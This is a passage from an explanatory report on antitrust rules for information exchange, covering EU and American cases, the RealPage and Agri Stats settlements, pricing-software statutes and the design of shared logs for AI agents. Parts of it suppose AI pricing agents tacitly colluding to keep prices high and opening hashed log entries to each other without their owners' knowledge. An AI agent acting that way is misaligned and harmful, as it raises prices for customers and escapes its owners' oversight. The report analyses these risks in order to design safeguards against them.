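Weighing each exchange separately leaves companies unsure what they may do. In the 1990s, the two American competition agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), published policy statements for health care that described a "safety zone". They would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages that met these conditions:

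- A third party, such as a trade association or a consultant, ran the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published figure, and none of them accounted for more than 25% of it.
- Readers could not work out what any one provider charged or paid.

The agencies wrote these conditions for hospitals and doctors, but companies in many other industries relied on them too. The conditions hide who cut a price much better than they hide that someone did. Suppose five bakeries of equal size run such a survey, and one of them cuts its price from 3 euros to 2.80. Three months later, the survey shows that the simple average has fallen from 3 euros to 2.96. If prices had been steady until then, the other four would know that someone had cheated, although not who. If all the sellers then start a price war, the condition for collusion is δ^k ≥ 1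 − 1/n. With n = 5 sellers and a delay of k = 3 months, they can collude if their monthly discount factor δ is at least 0.93, and most healthy companies have a higher one. The zone protects buyers better where prices move for many reasons, because a dip of 4 cents is then only weak evidence that someone cheated.

The Department of Justice withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, a senior department official, explained that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make old data more valuable to competitors than the agencies had assumed when they created the safety zone. In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors. These had their own safety zones, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

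A new administration regretted this second withdrawal. In February 2026, the FTC and the Department of Justice asked the public what new guidance should cover, suggesting algorithmic pricing and data sharing as possible topics, and took comments until 24 April. The agencies were still working on the guidance in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked lawyers in *The Prompt* (2026) what they wanted to see in it. No replacement seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026.

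In *Comments for the Record*, the think tank American Action Forum suggested a new safety zone based on a maximum share for any one firm, a minimum number of contributors, or both. But the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed fixed categories in their comments. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that they also wanted protection against collaborations that leave sellers knowing more than buyers.

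Courts were never bound to follow the old zone, and companies that still meet its conditions can be sued. In *Frozen Potato Ruling Highlights Data-Sharing Antitrust Risk*, Levine, Hampton and Matheson (2026) discuss a decision of 17 September 2026 about a concentrated industry that shared data through a benchmarking platform. They see a risk in such sharing even when the data are aggregated, anonymous and historical.

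American agencies are more relaxed about technical information. They said in a 2014 statement, which they have kept, that companies may generally share data on cyberattacks, such as the signatures of malicious software, because it differs from information about prices, output, customers or costs. AI developers who want to cooperate on safety have looked to this statement as a model. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers it useful for sharing weaknesses in models or reports of incidents. The statement does not settle whether developers may discuss release dates or the pace of development, because an agreement on those could limit output.

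### Europe's test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and also "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. Some of these restrict competition "by object", meaning they are harmful enough by nature that an authority doesn't have to show their effects. In other cases, it has to show actual or likely effects.

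The first European case about an information exchange alone concerned tractors. Since 1975, eight manufacturers and importers had received detailed figures on each other's retail sales and market shares in Britain. The figures came from the Department of Transport, so, like the Danish concrete prices, they did not depend on the companies' honesty. Four firms had 77% of the market, and demand was falling. In its 1992 decision, the Commission objected that the exchange let rivals respond sooner to any competitive move, which removed the surprise. It wrote that "uncertainty and secrecy between suppliers is a vital element of competition" in such a market. It also thought that outsiders would find it harder to enter without the data.

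The companies replied that they needed the figures to process warranty claims and judge their sales staff. The Commission answered that each company could compare its own sales with the industry total, which it did not object to their having. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the decision in 1998.

In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice ruled that a single meeting between competitors can be enough to break competition law if it removes uncertainty about when, how far and in what way they will change their conduct. Representatives of the five Dutch mobile operators had met once, in June 2001, and discussed cutting the commission they paid dealers for new subscriptions. The information that competitors share does not have to concern consumer prices. A firm that stays in the market after such a meeting is presumed to have used what it heard, unless it proves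 otherwise.

In July 2024, the Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to Portuguese banks in case C-298/22. From 2002 to 2013, 14 banks had sent each other monthly data on home loans, consumer credit and loans to companies. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024), the Portuguese authority had fined them 225 million euros without alleging any agreement on prices or customers. The data covered three things:

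- Current and future credit spreads, which are the gap between the rate a bank charges a borrower and the rate at which it funds itself.
- Risk variables, which set the spread for each type of customer, for instance by income.
- The amount that each bank had lent in the previous month.

The Court ruled that exchanging confidential and strategic information can restrict competition by object. Information is confidential if firms in the market do not already know it, and strategic if, combined with what they do know, it may reveal how a competitor intends to behave. Planned changes to credit spreads clearly qualify. The Court doubted that last month's lending figures alone would reveal a bank's intentions, but they might do so together with the other data.

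*Standalone Information Exchange* (Murray, 2024) lists seven arguments that did not persuade the Court. The banks argued that the contacts were sporadic, that a spread is only part of the price of a loan, and that nobody had shown that any bank changed its prices afterwards. The Court rejected these arguments because the exchange could still reduce uncertainty. Comparing performance would not excuse exchanging future plans either, although comparing production methods might be harmless. The banks also argued that consumer law required them to publish the information. The Court left the Portuguese judges to check whether the banks had exchanged more information than the law required, or exchanged it earlier than required.

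*Autonomer Informationsaustausch als bezweckte Wettbewerbsbeschränkung* (Wingerter, 2024) mentions high concentration and barriers to entry when describing the ruling, so the ruling may not apply to a market with many small sellers. The Portuguese competition court upheld the fines in September 2024, but an appeal court decided in February 2025 that the case was time-barred.

In the information-exchange chapter of its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission treats exchanges of rivals' current or future prices, planned output and future strategy as restrictions by object. For other data, it considers the market and the features of the exchange. One firm can break the rules by volunteering its plans, and rivals that listen without objecting can also become liable. A company that receives an unwanted price list should therefore reply that it does not want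 such information, or report it.

Korea took a similar route by changing its law. In 2015, its Supreme Court overturned fines on instant-noodle makers because their exchange of price information did not by itself prove an agreement. In 2020, parliament amended the competition act to treat some information exchanges as unlawful collusion and to let the Korea Fair Trade Commission presume an agreement more easily when prices move together. Berger, Kavanagh and colleagues describe the commission's first action under the new rules, against major banks that had exchanged detailed loan data.

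### How the criteria fit the economics

Both legal systems judge an exchange by much the same features, most of which also appear in the theory of collusion. Mondaq's *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges* stresses that, after the Portuguese ruling, no single feature, such as the age of the data, decides whether information is strategic.

**Future plans.** Statements about future prices help sellers settle on a price, and sellers can test them without losing customers because the prices are not yet in effect. Eight American airlines did this through a fare database they jointly owned. An airline could attach a future first or last ticket date to a fare, wait for the others to do the same, and change the date if they did not. After several rounds of proposals, they raised cheap fares by 20 dollars each way on hundreds of routes. The case ended in a settlement that banned such dates.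 By contrast, the Court of Justice overturned the Commission's decision against wood pulp producers who had announced prices in advance. Overgaard and Møllgaard attribute this partly to the producers not having revised their announcements, which made the announcements closer to firm offers.

Older data lengthen the delay k before sellers notice cheating. The European Commission sets no fixed age at which data count as old, because that depends on how often sellers set new prices. Its 2011 guidelines suggested that data become historic when they are several times older than the average contract. A three-month-old price for concrete is a poor guide to current prices if they change weekly, but it still applies under a yearly contract. The American limit of three months did not vary with how often prices changed.

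Japan's competition authority generally lets companies exchange totals that do not reveal individual figures, but it made an exception for the only two makers of titanium sponge, since each could have subtracted its own figure from the total to find the other's. With three contributors, each can find only the sum of the other two. The European Commission asked for at least three firms in a case about cartonboard and at least four in one about waste paper. A minimum number is not enough when one firm is much larger than the rest, since a total that is 90% one company's sales nearly reveals that company's figure. The American rule addressed this by capping each company's share of the total at 25%.

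Even a total that hides every firm's figure can help sellers collude, as *Information exchange in cartels* argues against the usual legal view.

Authorities are less worried when customers can see the same data as competitors. But even public data may be hard to collect. In an example from the 2011 guidelines, four companies that own all of a country's petrol stations phone each other with their current prices. Every station displays its prices, but the Commission did not regard them as genuinely public because a driver or a rival would have to travel around the country to gather them. Access does not guarantee that buyers are protected. Anyone could read the Danish newsletter, and Chilean motorists could look up every station. Overgaard and Møllgaard's ideal is a market where buyers know everything and rivals know nothing about each other, which they admit is a caricature.

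A cartel needs regular data to monitor its members, because a yearly report would let a cheat profit undetected for months. But competitors can share a plan to raise prices in a single contact, so courts give little weight to the defence that contacts were rare when they concerned future conduct.

Collusion is easier with fewer sellers, but the theory doesn't set a sharp limit above which it becomes impossible. If sellers notice cheating after a month, 18 of them need a monthly discount factor of at least about 0.94 to collude, so the 18 box makers could have done so in theory. Easy entry was a better reason to doubt that they could keep prices high.

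Overgaard and Møllgaard, following the economist Kai-Uwe Kühn, turn these considerations into starting presumptions for authorities.

| Information | Starting presumption | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Future prices and output, shared privately | Ban | Nothing, since benefits are hard to find |
| Future prices and output, announced publicly, especially as a commitment to buyers | Allow | Detailed analysis of the case |
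| Each firm's past and present prices and quantities | Suspect | The firms prove that the exchange is harmless |
| Each firm's past and present costs and demand | Allow | The authority proves harm |
| Aggregated data | Allow | The authority proves harm, after checking how much the aggregation hides |

This is stricter than the Portuguese ruling on past sales. The Court of Justice asked whether last month's lending figures revealed what a bank would do next, but a cartel may want those figures to check whether a member cheated. An authority can still challenge an exchange of past sales by showing its effects, as the Commission did with tractor sales, but that takes more work than proving a restriction by object.

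### Taking data away from cement makers

A ban on information exchange cannot help when sellers learn enough from legitimate publications to coordinate. In such cases, the British competition authority can investigate a whole market and impose remedies without accusing anyone of an offence. In 2013, the Competition Commission, which then ran these investigations, provisionally found that the main cement producers in Great Britain were coordinating. It said that the three established producers, who faced one new entrant, knew too much about each other's businesses. It estimated the cost to customers at more than 180 million pounds over three years.

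Cement producers sent customers letters announcing price increases, and rival producers learned of the increases from these letters. According to Pearson's *Competition Commission promises hard-hitting action in the cement market*, the possible remedies included selling plants, banning such announcements and restricting the publication of industry data. The article compares the case with a Danish one in which an authority had published such data.

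The final report, in January 2014, adopted all three kinds of remedy. Orders made in 2016 banned general price-announcement letters and delayed the release of data on cement production and sales by at least three months. Prices had risen in Denmark despite the same delay, but the Danish newsletter gave each site's prices, while the British restrictions mainly concerned industry figures. There were so few producers that each could have used a recent total to estimate its market share quite closely and notice when it was losing share. The authority also required a producer to sell a plant, so later cement prices cannot show how much the delay achieved on its own.

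## Do those rules reach pricing software and AI agents?

The plasterboard makers' phone calls and the cement producers' letters worked because people heard or read them and acted on them. Pricing software can turn rivals' figures into a recommended price without any seller seeing the figures. In the United States, the rules on information exchange apply to such software when rivals feed it private data, although the main federal cases have ended in settlements. Courts are still deciding how the law treats rivals who merely use the same program. The rules probably do not apply when separate AI agents keep prices high by reading a common record and their owners have agreed on nothing.

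### Rivals that give one company their private data

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it on 23 August 2024, and in January 2025 they added six apartment management companies to the suit. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's programs used competing landlords' confidential records, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The programs pulled these records from the software that landlords use to run their buildings, then recommended a rent for each type of apartment.

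The government alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share this information, and that they had agreed to use programs that align rents, partly through "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department on 24 November 2025. The settlement sets different rules for running the software and for training its models. When the software recommends a rent, it may use only public data and the landlord's own private data, with narrow exceptions. For example, if a building has less than two years of history, the software may use figures from a building in another metropolitan area.

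Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage's software may not show a landlord another owner's private data "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age". RealPage may still use other landlords' private data to train the models behind the recommendations, provided the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. It may use the rents in those data only to train a model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. Its three current models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on such data may not distinguish areas within the country at all.

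The limit on detail probably does more to prevent collusion than the limit on age. A few healthy firms could collude even if they noticed cheating only after a year, but a landlord cannot detect cheating from a statewide model that never shows it a neighbour's rents. The settlement also weakens the alignment that the government complained of. Landlords must be free to override a recommendation, and any cap on rent cuts must match the cap on rent increases.

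In February 2026, the American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit, sent the government a commentary criticising its deal with RealPage. The government defended the deal, and Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported on 19 May that a federal judge had approved it. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend that period by up to 18 months. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. North Carolina was still pursuing its own claims, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

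Renters also sued, and by mid-October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee had given final approval to about $360 million in settlements with dozens of landlords, according to *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026).

Agri Stats, an Indiana company, collected prices, output and costs from meat processors' accounting systems and sent them back in detailed reports, as a trade association might once have done. The processors in the scheme sold more than 90% of the country's chicken and turkey and 80% of its pork, according to *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026), from the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group. Restaurants and grocery chains could not get the reports.

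The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in September 2023. It was concerned that processors could use the reports to "effectively monitor output decisions by their competitors", as quoted in MLex's *US DOJ submits competitive impact statement for Agri Stats settlement* (2026). This applies Stigler's argument to the chicken industry. The two sides settled on 7 May 2026, eleven days before the original trial date, and the court gave final approval on 11 September, according to Clough's *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement* (2026).

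Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant* (2026) describes a proposed settlement under which Agri Stats must stop offering its sales reports in their old form. It may not name the companies behind a figure, rank them or reveal how many contributed. It must sell its remaining reports to any interested American buyer for no more than the average price it charges small processors. The table compares both settlements with the safety zone that the American agencies withdrew in 2023.

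| | Former safety zone | RealPage | Agri Stats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age of data | More than 3 months | 12 months, for training only | 45 days on average, 90 days for production decisions |
| Private data that rivals may see | Averages from at least five firms, none above 25% | None, with narrow exceptions | Aggregated figures, such as quartiles |
| Access for buyers | Not required | Not required | Required |
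| Court-appointed monitor | None | 3 years, or up to 4.5 | 7 years |

The Agri Stats settlement allows newer data than the old safety zone did. If ten processors could detect cheating after 45 days, they would need a monthly discount factor of at least about 0.93 to collude, compared with 0.97 if detection took three months. The ban on names and rankings makes it harder to punish only the processor that cheated, but the processors could still react together to a shift in the quartiles.

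The settlement therefore relies heavily on buyers reading the reports. The antitrust lawyer Basel Musharbash objected in Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* that the settlement legalises price-fixing as long as the processors "bring the giant retailers and distributors in on the game". Agri Stats denied any illegal conduct. Supermarket chains have more reason to study meat prices than Danish builders had to study concrete prices, so access may help them bargain, but a small restaurant may not find the reports worth buying.

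The settlements bind only the companies that signed them, and neither federal case produced a ruling on whether the exchange was unlawful. The settlements do show what the Justice Department will accept.

### Rivals that use the same software

RealPage's settlement leaves rival landlords free to use the same program if it bases its prices on public data. *Gibson v. Cendyn* is the leading appeals decision on whether using the same program is enough to break the law. Guests at hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued the hotels and Cendyn, whose software recommended room rates. At first the guests alleged that the hotels had agreed with each other to license the software and follow its recommendations. After a district judge dismissed the case, the guests dropped that claim and appealed on the narrower claim that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices.

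In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on 15 August against hotel guests who had challenged the hotels' licences for pricing software. The guests had to show that the licences caused a restraint on competition in the market for hotel rooms. The licences did not limit how the hotels competed, and the guests had not shown that the software's operation did so either. The court refused to presume harm just because several competitors hire the same supplier and prices then rise.

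The judges accepted that an agreement among the hotels to follow the software's recommendations would harm competition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic Collusion Theories Check Out Time* (2025). They found no such harm in hotels deciding independently to use the software, even if each knew that its rivals used it too. The hotels had given Cendyn private data, but the guests had not sufficiently alleged that the software used one hotel's data to advise another. Mondaq's *Room Rate Roulette* notes that a footnote in the ruling left open whether sharing confidential data would have changed the court's analysis. The full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take it on 20 April 2026.

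If three bakeries separately subscribed to a program that reads the prices in each other's windows, they would therefore probably not be liable under *Gibson*. Their customers could still pay more, as the margins of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software suggest.

On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, allowed a similar case about the same software, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), to proceed. Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels alleged that the software combined the hotels' private data in real time, that the hotels accepted its recommendations 90% of the time, and that Cendyn scored the hotels on how often they rejected them. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%, although a casino normally gains from filling its rooms with gamblers.

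The Third Circuit still required an agreement between the hotels. Similar prices alone do not prove one, so a plaintiff also needs "plus factors", such as a motive to collude or conduct against a firm's own interest. The court found enough of both in the complaint. It also said that AI software can let competitors coordinate without communicating, and that real-time monitoring helps a cartel police its members. But in a footnote, it cited a 2019 paper by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, which found that better demand forecasts can make undercutting more tempting, much as in Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory.

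Lawyers disagree about whether the two courts conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the Third Circuit's decision may lead to Supreme Court review. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) attributes the different outcomes to different allegations, which seems the better explanation. The Las Vegas guests had dropped the claim that the hotels agreed with each other, while the Atlantic City guests built their case on it. The Third Circuit only decided that the case could go ahead, so the Atlantic City guests still have to prove how the software worked.

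### New statutes on pricing software

Some American legislatures have written rules for pricing software instead of waiting for the courts. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", defined as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to recommend or influence a price. The definition does not distinguish public data from private data. The law forbids people to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce anyone into adopting a price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs do not have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

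AB 325 would therefore help guests in a case like *Gibson* get past the first stage if they alleged a conspiracy. It would not help them if the hotels had decided to use the software independently and without coercion, because the law does not ban common algorithms as such.

New York's law on rents, in force since 15 December 2025, covers software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning that it collects information on prices, supply or leases from two or more landlords, analyses it by computer and recommends rents or other terms. No one may operate such software and thereby facilitate, knowingly or with reckless disregard, an agreement between landlords not to compete. Landlords also may not, knowingly or with reckless disregard, set rents on the software's advice. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that it violates free speech because it also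 restricts advice based on public data.

San Francisco was the first city to ban rent-setting software, in 2024, and other cities, including Philadelphia and Minneapolis, followed. San Francisco's ban covers programs that use competitors' non-public data, so it is closer to the RealPage settlement than to New York's law. RealPage sued Berkeley over its ban in April 2025, again on free-speech grounds. In the summer of 2026, New Jersey enacted the FAIR Act and the Fair Price Protection Act to regulate rent-setting algorithms and prices based on personal data. Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* lists them alongside the court cases as signs of closer scrutiny.

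Lawmakers wrote all these laws with a shared program in mind. A log that only stores entries would not perform New York's coordinating function by itself, because it makes no recommendations. A landlord's own agent might perform it if the agent gathered other landlords' leases from the log and advised on rents.

### Separate agents that read a common record

Suppose each of the three bakeries runs its own AI agent to set the price of bread. The agents come from different suppliers and never exchange messages. The bakeries have joined a shared log so that cafés can check deliveries and prices, and each agent reads the others' entries. After some weeks, all three charge 3 euros, because each agent has learned that the others respond quickly to a price cut.

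American courts would probably find nothing illegal in this. The Third Circuit, despite its concern about AI, still looked for a common understanding between the sellers. The cafés could point out that a bakery with idle ovens did not cut its price, apparently against its own interest. But that also fits tacit collusion, because a seller gains by not cutting its price if it expects its rivals to respond. The agents' notes would not prove an agreement either. An agent that writes to itself about avoiding a price war is predicting what its rivals will do, and courts allow human managers to make such predictions.

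Courts have tolerated tacit collusion partly because it is hard to sustain. The Third Circuit quoted a 1993 Supreme Court ruling that sellers without an agreement must rely on "uncertain and ambiguous signals". A shared log would give AI agents exact records, which would weaken this reason for tolerating tacit collusion without changing the rule allowing it.

Another reason is that a court could more easily write a workable remedy for an AI agent than for a human seller. The lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could hardly order a seller to set its price as if it had no rivals. With an AI agent, a court could come closer to that by ordering the owner to hide rivals' prices from the agent. Doing so lowered prices in the experiments that tried it. RealPage has accepted a version of this restriction for private data.

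European law is somewhat wider because it also covers concerted practices, although firms may still adapt to what they observe their competitors doing. In 2016, the Court of Justice ruled on a case about Lithuanian travel agencies that shared an online booking system, Eturas. The system's operator had sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly or reporting the message to the authorities. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

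That ruling could apply to a log with a free-text field. If one bakery's agent wrote that it would hold its price at 3 euros until June, and the other agents read this and did the same, the entry would resemble the operator's message. But as of December 2026, no court seems to have decided whether an owner "knows" what only its agent has read.

Regulators have been clearer that owners cannot blame their software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's direction or control, and hold the firm liable for what the algorithm does. This makes the firm answerable for unlawful conduct, such as a promise between agents, but it does not make tacit collusion unlawful. For this reason the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked in *Algorithms and Collusion* in 2017 whether the law's idea of an agreement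 should change. In a 2021 research paper, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority treated collusion between independent algorithms as a real possibility, but found it unclear how likely it was in practice.

### Could joining the log be the agreement?

Competition authorities might try to close this gap by examining the owners' decision to join the log, even if their agents never agreed on anything. Each owner knew that its rivals would read its entries, and joined partly because it could read theirs.

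American courts have accepted similar reasoning. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had spoken to each other. It was enough that each had joined the plan knowing that it depended on the others joining.

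The Justice Department (2026) used a similar argument against Willow Bridge, one of the landlords in the RealPage case. It claimed that Willow Bridge and its competitors had agreed to align their prices by licensing and using RealPage's software, since they understood its likely effect. The settlement it proposed on 6 July 2026 would also bar Willow Bridge's own software from using a third party's non-public data. A similar term would stop a bakery's own agent from reading rival bakeries' private log entries.

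The argument fits RealPage better than a log, because RealPage's programs recommended rents and, according to the government, pushed them up, while a log only shows entries. It is also hard to reconcile with *Gibson*, in which hotels made independent choices even though they knew their rivals used the same software. A plaintiff in the western states would have to show that the log's terms or operation restrained competition. It would be easier to treat the log as an information exchange, since companies that regularly send each other their prices have at least agreed to exchange them, as the box makers had in *Container*. The court would then apply the rule of reason.

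The owners could reply that they keep the log for safety or accountability, since customers need to check deliveries and an investigator may have to reconstruct what an agent did. Such a purpose matters in law. In 1984, a federal appeals court overturned an FTC order against makers of antiknock additives for petrol, who had each announced price rises in advance and promised customers the best price. Without an agreement, the court required evidence that the companies had meant to harm competition or had no independent, legitimate business reason for their conduct. Under that test, a company that could show why it needed a log would have a good defence, unless it had joined in order to watch its rivals.

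But a good reason for keeping a log does not justify everything in it. The plasterboard makers in *Gypsum* and the tractor makers in Europe both gave practical reasons for their exchanges, and both lost. A court could object that a bakery does not need its rival's prices to prove that its own bread arrived on time. The owners' defence would be weakest for prices and customer names, which an investigator may need but rival sellers do not.

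Opening the log to customers would help the owners, since both American settlements are more lenient about information that buyers can see. Under the Justice Department's proposed terms for Willow Bridge, data can still count as public if it requires a paid subscription. A log that anyone could pay to read might therefore count as public, even if every competitor subscribed and few customers did.

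## Can a shared log support honest cooperation without helping a cartel?

A log that recorded bakeries' deliveries but not their prices could help cafés much more than it helped a cartel. A café choosing a bakery wants to know whether the bread arrives on time, while a cartel wants to know what each bakery charged for it. The log would still help the cartel somewhat, because some details, such as the date of a sale, are useful to both.

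### What partners and cartels look for

The table compares the two uses of a log field by field.

| Field | What a partner learns from it | What a cartel learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's identity | Whose record this is | Whom to punish |
| Tasks completed | Whether the seller does what it promises | How much the seller is selling |
| Defects and late deliveries | How good the work is | Little |
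| Disputes | How the seller treats complaints | Little, unless they concern the price |
| Price | Whether others pay less | Who is giving discounts |
| Quantity | How much experience the seller has | Who is gaining sales |
| Customer | Whether the review comes from a real buyer | Which customers have moved, and to whom |
| Time | Whether the record is recent | When the cheating began |

The clearest difference is that records of defects and disputes matter to honest partners, while price matters most to a cartel. Both can use the seller's identity, the customer, the time and the quantity.

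A partner doesn't need to know the exact quantity a seller has delivered. Suppose the log confirms only that a bakery got at least 95 of its last 100 deliveries right. A bakery that botches one delivery in ten would have about a 6% chance of passing, compared with about 39% if the test were 19 of the last 20, so a café benefits from the longer record. But rival bakeries would learn only that this one had made at least 100 deliveries, which could have taken a month or a year.

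Reviews under ERC-8004, the standard for registering AI agents, are not well suited to either honest cooperation or collusion. Each review includes the agent and the client's address, and the blockchain records the date. The task and a proof of payment are optional. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the reviews on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* More than 98% contained neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' payments that uses their data.

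Without such evidence, reviews are easy to fake. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as likely fake accounts acting together. After they removed those accounts' reviews, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no reviews left. Neither a cartel nor an honest buyer would learn much from such a log.

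### Leaving out prices

A café loses little if the log leaves out what other cafés paid, since it can ask several bakeries for a quote. It would lose more without evidence that a sale took place. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), Xiong and colleagues note that an agent can link a claim of payment to a transaction hash, the code that identifies a payment on a blockchain. On a public blockchain, anyone can then look up the payment and read the amount. They matched payments to agents through the payout addresses in the registry, although they found the routing of payments complex. Rival sellers could do the same, so leaving prices out of the log protects customers only if the payments are private too.

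A log can tie reviews to sales without showing a price. In the August 2025 draft of ERC-8004 on Ethereum's website, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to review it. This makes it harder for a stranger to invent a bad review, but an agent could still authorise fake clients. A payment company could instead confirm that a client had paid without revealing the amount. Faking a review would then require a real payment, though a seller could pay itself through a fake client and lose only the fees.

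Sellers could also post prices or propose increases in fields meant for something else. For example, an ERC-8004 review has two tags that the client can word freely, and anyone can attach a response to it. A fixed list of permitted entries would prevent most of this, but would also exclude unusual complaints.

### When sellers open their own entries

Many designs hide details by recording only their hashes. Hashing a price alone does not hide it, because a rival could hash all 101 prices from 2.00 to 3.00 euros and see which one matches. Engineers prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing it.

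Sellers can still get round this safeguard. A bakery can send its rivals an invoice together with the random number, and they can check that the two produce the hash in the log. The rivals then know that the bakery didn't forge the invoice later to deceive them, and they can treat a refusal to send it as a sign of cheating. The lysine and citric acid cartels paid auditors for this kind of assurance, which a log of hashes would provide free. Sellers can get round a delay in the same way, by opening their own entries early.

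The log could prevent this by giving the random number only to the customer and an auditor. Then the bakery could not prove its price to anyone, but it would need the auditor's help in a dispute with a customer.

Even without that protection, hiding the entries means that sellers must contact each other to monitor prices. If everyone can read the prices, sellers can monitor each other without any contact, and competition law rarely applies. If they have to send each other invoices instead, they are exchanging confidential information, which the law restricts and which leaves evidence. Hiding the entries helps less if AI agents open them to one another without their owners' knowledge.

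### Delaying publication

A delay gives a cheat time to profit before the others find out. To see how long it must be, suppose that cheating shows only in the log, T years later, and that future profit loses value at a yearly rate r, so a euro earned t years from now is worth e^(−rt) euros today. The earlier condition for collusion, δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n, still applies, with e^(−rT) in place of δ^k. A delay therefore breaks an agreement among n sellers when

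T > −ln(1 − 1/n)/r.

If r is 0.05, which is close to an ordinary interest rate, four sellers can collude despite a delay of up to about 5.8 years. If the market also has an even chance of ending each year, r rises by the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, to 0.74. A delay of five months is then enough to prevent collusion.

| Sellers | Delay that breaks collusion, r = 0.05 | Delay that breaks collusion, r = 0.74 |
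|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 years | 11.2 months |
| 4 | 5.8 years | 4.7 months |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.7 months |

The customary three-month delay looks short compared with most of these figures. At r = 0.05, it would break up only groups of 81 or more sellers, and at r = 0.74 only groups of six or more. For it to break up a group of four, r would have to exceed 1.15, which means that a euro of profit a year away would be worth less than 32 cents today. So it is unsurprising that concrete prices around Aarhus could rise even though the published figures were three months old.

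The formula also understates the delay needed to break a cartel, because it assumes that a cheating seller takes every customer at once. If cheating raises a seller's profit by only half, as in Overgaard and Møllgaard's more general version, the delay has to exceed ln(3)/r. That is 22 years at r = 0.05 and almost 18 months at r = 0.74. Sellers who lose regular customers may also suspect cheating before they read the log.

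Impatience can help customers because one impatient seller is enough to undo an agreement among patient ones. Keppo and colleagues found lower prices when they paired a patient AI agent with an impatient one. But the log's designer doesn't choose how patient the sellers are, and an owner can tell an agent to value future profits.

Delaying the log's records by years would make them nearly useless to honest users. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an agent's identity should include the version of its model or software, and owners change these often, so a record from five years ago would describe a different product. The log should therefore publish delivery records immediately and delay only prices and quantities.

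Delay can even help cartels that have divided the market, because old figures are less useful to a member planning an intrusion.

### Publishing only averages

A log could publish each bakery's rate of late deliveries, averaged across its customers, so that a café can tell which bakery delivers late. For prices, it could publish only a single average for the town, which would keep each bakery's prices hidden. But even an industry average can help sellers notice that someone has cheated on a price agreement.

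The usual protection is a minimum number of contributors, such as the five required by the old American safety zone. Counting contributors is harder when they are software agents, because one owner can register many of them. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found that the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents.

A seller that runs several agents could learn a rival's price from a published average. Suppose the log publishes the average price of five selling agents, and one bakery secretly runs four of them, all charging 3 euros. If the average is 2.96 euros, the bakery can work out that the fifth agent charged 2.80. To prevent this, the log has to count owners instead of agents and check who they are. Honest owners then have to reveal their identity to whoever runs the log, and small ones may find the checks expensive.

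### Keeping sellers out of the record-keeping

Even a log with no readable prices tells its record-keepers that sales are taking place. Cong and He therefore proposed separating them from the sellers, and they also worked out what happens if the separation is incomplete. Suppose a seller receives a request to confirm any given sale with probability z. After N sales, the chance that it has received at least one request, and so knows that buyers came, is

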